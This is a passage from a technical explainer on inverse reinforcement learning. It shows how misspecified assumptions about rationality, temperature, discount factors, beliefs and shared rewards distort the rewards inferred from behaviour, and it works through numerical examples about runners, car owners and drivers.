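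These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation is one character long, so Armstrong and Mindermann require a language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

They do not prove that the true explanation is more complex than the indifferent one, but they give reasons to expect it. People will pay more or less for an item after seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of someone's planner would have to include many such details. It would also have to identify which choices were mistakes, and judgments about that differ between cultures and even for the same person on different occasions.

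In the published reviews (NIPS, 2018), one reviewer objected that the paper hadn't justified this part of the argument and that its theorems allowed differences in program length that could be large. These differences matter because, under the usual simplicity prior, an explanation that needs ten more bits is about a thousand times less probable. The reviewer was convinced by the authors' reply on the complexity of the true explanation, but still thought the result about losses added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues. Another reviewer criticized the lack of experiments with people and noted that existing methods perform well even without recovering the true reward. This last point is fair when the goal is imitation, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know the expert's aims.

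Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable reward or a mistake. People already seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Evans and colleagues (2015), for example, started from known human biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred both a person's preferences and how strongly the person showed those biases.

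Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, and each leads her to call through a different calculation. Inspecting the calculation would reveal her aim, provided the observer knew what each part of it stood for.

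Few people would object to assuming that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption rules out the fully reversed planner, but it doesn't rule out any of the mistakes in the opening table.

### The wrong rule for choosing

Even if people favour better actions, they may not follow the entropy-regularised formula. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value if the person always chooses the best action from then on. An entropy-regularised expert allows for their own future randomness. The two rules agree for the runner, because being in A is worth x more than being in B under either rule. But with λ = 1, a Boltzmann-rational car owner services a worn car 73 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for an entropy-regularised one.

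Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors of this kind an observer can afford. They consider one environment and unlimited data, and ask whether the inferred reward still gives the right answers there:

| Rule the observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
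| Boltzmann rationality | Any rule that gives every action some probability and makes the best actions likeliest | A wrong temperature only |
| Entropy regularisation | A wrong temperature, and some others that are hard to describe | A wrong temperature only |
| Strict optimality | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't reveal the ranking |

Boltzmann rationality does well in the middle column because the observer gives the highest Q to the most common action. If that action is the best one, the observer gets the best policy right, however wrong the exact probabilities are, but this guarantee doesn't extend to new environments.

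With two environments, the observer may be able to tell from the equations that the assumed choice rule is wrong. Suppose the car owner is Boltzmann-rational, the observer assumes entropy regularisation, and there are records from before and after the garage got worse. The observer calculates from the log-odds that a sound car is worth 5 more than a worn one with the good garage and 7.5 more with the bad one. From the first record, the observer then infers that the reward for a service is 0.31 higher for a sound car than for a worn one, and from the second, 0.19 higher. The true difference is 0. No reward fits both records exactly, but the observer would need a lot of data to notice such a small discrepancy.

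### Temperature

If all the experts have the same temperature, an observer who assumes the wrong one only gets the scale of the reward wrong. For example, if both runners have a temperature of 1.2 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred reward is (1.83, 0), which still correctly predicts how they would behave in a new environment.

The trouble starts when the temperatures differ. Rolland and colleagues use the same λ for both experts in their equations, so any difference in log-odds has to come from the environments. With λ₂ for the second runner's temperature, the log-odds are really

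L₁ = y + γx

L₂ = (y + γρx)/λ₂

If the second runner has p = 3/4 and λ₂ = 1.2, then L₂ is 0.46 instead of 0.55. The observer attributes the whole difference between L₁ and L₂ to the less reliable runs and infers that x = 4 × (1.10 − 0.46) = 2.56. The true value is 2.20, so the error is tolerable.

If the second runner has p = 0.99, the same mistake makes the inferred rewards badly wrong. That runner runs 71.0 per cent of the time instead of 74.6 per cent. The observer has to explain the drop by a change of one percentage point in how often runs work, and therefore infers that x is 20.1 and y is −8.97. If the second runner's temperature were 0.8, the inferred x would be −24.7, and the observer would conclude that the runners hate being fit. Nearly identical environments magnify this mistake as much as sampling errors, but more data would reduce only the sampling errors.

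One solution is to watch the second runner in another environment. With p = 1/2, running doesn't affect fitness, so the log-odds L₃ are y/λ₂. The three equations together give

λ₂ = L₁/(2L₂ − L₃)

when the second runner's other environment has p = 3/4. Here L₃ is 0, and the formula gives 1.2. This works only if the runner's temperature stays the same in both environments. Someone who is more careful when more is at stake would need a different model.

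### Discount factors

Even a tiny error in the discount factor can distort the inferred reward much more than a wrong temperature can. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They first remove the parts of each reward that cannot affect how it ranks policies, then rescale what is left to a length of 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. At a distance of 0.5, the rescaled rewards are 60 degrees apart.

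If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, it is provably impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5, provided only that actions sometimes affect what happens next.

The runner with p = 1 shows why. Suppose γ is 0.5 but the observer assumes 0.49. The rewards that seem to fit satisfy y + 0.49x = ln 3, such as x = −1,000 and y = 491.1. With the true discount factor, someone with this reward would have log-odds of 491.1 − 500 = −8.9 and would almost never run. The error in the log-odds is the error in γ multiplied by x, so it can be large even when the error in γ is small, because x can be arbitrarily large in magnitude.

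The theorem therefore describes the worst case among all possible rewards. If the observer knows that x is between −5 and 5, the same error in γ changes the log-odds by at most 0.05. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward might avoid some of their negative results. A second expert also helps, because it rules out an enormous x. With the runners at p = 1 and p = 3/4, assuming γ = 0.49 for both gives (2.24, 0), which is almost right.

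Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed policy. Under any rule in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, two almost identical policies can come from rewards that are nearly as far apart as possible. At p = 1, someone with the reward (2, −0.999) runs 50.02 per cent of the time and someone with (2, −1.001) runs 49.98 per cent. The first slightly prefers running and the second slightly prefers resting, so the distance between their rewards is 1. But both are almost indifferent, so confusing them would do either very little harm in that environment. The distance does not reflect this because it rescales every reward to the same length.

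An observer can sometimes infer an unknown discount factor. Rawat and Rust report that Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed how to do so when people's beliefs are correct and the reward satisfies certain restrictions.

The entropy-regularised car owner shows how a restriction can help. Suppose the observer knows that a service costs the same whether the car is sound or worn. A service leads to a sound car in either case, so the only difference in its appeal comes from what the owner would otherwise do. The logarithms of the two probabilities of a service therefore differ by exactly the gap in value between a sound car and a worn one, which is 4.68. Putting this into the equations for the log-odds gives

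r(sound, drive) − r(worn, drive) = 5.81 − 3.51γ

If the observer also knows that the reward for driving a sound car is 3 higher than for driving a worn one, γ must be 0.8. Without knowing this difference, the observer can fit any discount factor to the owner's behaviour, each with a corresponding difference between the two rewards.

### Beliefs

People act on their beliefs about what an action will do, and those beliefs can be wrong. In the opening table, one runner believes that runs work nine times in ten when they work three times in four. *Human irrationality* models this illusion of control by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling the results to add up to one. With n = 2, a probability of 3/4 becomes 9/10. As n grows, the runner comes to believe that runs always work and chooses to run 75 per cent of the time. An observer who assumed correct beliefs would then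 infer (0, 1.10) and conclude that both runners run for pleasure.

Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Without it, there are far too many unknowns. For one runner in one environment, the observer would have to infer four rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount factor from two observed numbers.

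Skalse and Abate (2024) also prove that any error in the transition probabilities, however small, rules out a guarantee below 0.5. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. The earlier runner, for example, gets 1 for a run that works and −3 for one that doesn't. If both rewards are multiplied by 1,000, they still average zero at p = 3/4, but at p = 0.76 they average 40, and the runner would almost always run. As with discount factors, the worst case needs enormous rewards. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the same problems should arise for most models of behaviour.

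Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs instead, if they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025). A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers could set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some further restrictions, they inferred what servers believed about how serve direction affected their chances.

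However, beliefs can stay hidden even from someone who could set any reward r(s,a) and see how a strict expert responded. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves that two sets of transition probabilities lead to the same optimal actions for every such reward exactly when a single matrix L satisfies

I − γP(a) = (I − γQ(a))L, for every action a

Here P(a) and Q(a) are the two transition matrices for action a, and each row of L sums to one. If there are n states and every transition probability is positive, n(n − 1) numbers remain hidden. For the runner with p = 3/4, that is two of the four transition probabilities.

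For example, the world in which fitness lasts, from the section on two experts, satisfies this equation together with the ordinary world at p = 3/4. Whatever a runner wanted, believing in one world rather than the other would not change their choices. Mistaking one for the other is harmless for inferring the reward, because exactly the same rewards r(s,a) fit under both beliefs. False beliefs that change behaviour, such as overconfidence, do cause harm.

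Batra also shows that rewards that depend on the next state usually identify the transition probabilities. An observer could offer the runner a bonus for each run after which the runner is fit the next day. In the ordinary world, the runner would expect to earn it for three runs in four. Someone who believed that fitness lasts would expect to earn it for every run when fit, but for only 60 per cent of runs when unfit. The two would therefore respond differently to the bonus.

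### Irrationality that helps

A bias that the observer understands can make behaviour more informative. Suppose a coach convinces the runner with p = 3/4 that runs work nine times in ten, and the share of runs rises from 63.4 to 70.7 per cent. An observer who knows about the coach can treat the periods before and after the coaching as two environments, with p = 3/4 and p = 0.9, and recover (2.20, 0) from a single runner whose real environment never changed. Without that knowledge, the observer will find that no fixed reward explains both periods.

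*Human irrationality* tests this idea on simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and a tendency to treat losses and gains differently. In 20 random environments with ten states each, the observer knew the kind and degree of irrationality and had to identify the reward from 64 possibilities. For every kind except the bias about losses and gains, some degree of irrationality led to better inference than perfect rationality.

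A driving simulation shows where the extra information comes from. The simulation used four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged under some rewards, but tried to overtake by leaving the road if speed mattered enough. Watching the three-step driver gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the reward, while watching the seven-step driver gave almost none.

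The benefit disappears if the observer misunderstands the bias. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality instead of the true bias, inference was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one grid, a person goes to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger, more distant one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

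The observer's model didn't always have to be exact. An observer who assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true of an observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But the people being observed were all simulated, each with a single programmed bias. The researchers used simulations partly because nobody can look up a real person's true reward to check the answer, and they couldn't control which biases a real person has.

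### Experts who want different things

The remaining assumption is that the experts share a reward. In the last row of the opening table, both runners run only to be fit, but one cares half as much as the other. The observer takes the second runner's lower share of runs as a sign that both dislike running. If the second runner instead runs purely for pleasure, with a reward of (0, 1.10), both runners run 75 per cent of the time. The observer then wrongly concludes that the first runner also runs for pleasure.

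The equations can reveal some differences between the runners. For example, if the second runner enjoys running only when already fit, the equations have no solution, because only that runner's choices depend on being fit.

A difference between the two experts' rewards stays hidden when a single reward fits both experts. A reward fits an expert if it equals that expert's own reward plus a shaping term from that expert's environment, so the hidden differences are exactly the sums of one shaping term from each environment. If the environments pass the rank condition, these sums form a space of 2|S| − 1 dimensions. For the runners, that is three of the four dimensions in which their rewards could differ. In a problem with 18 states and 5 actions, it is only 35 of 90, so a difference drawn at random would almost certainly show up in perfect data.

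If both experts act in the same environment, the two sets of shaping terms coincide and only |S| dimensions stay hidden. Observing experts in the same environment is therefore a better test of whether they share a reward, although different environments are better for finding out what the reward is. The safest design is to watch each expert in both environments, so that the observer can infer their rewards separately and compare them without assuming that they are the same.

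Records of real behaviour rarely come from such a design. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review studies of how people choose routes and plan their days. They warn that a flexible reward can fit errors in the recorded trips, the effects of congestion and the absence of some options as if they were preferences. A driver who never uses a certain bridge may dislike it, or the bridge may have been closed. They find good evidence that these methods can work on large road networks, but little on whether the inferred rewards predict what people do after an actual change, or in another city.
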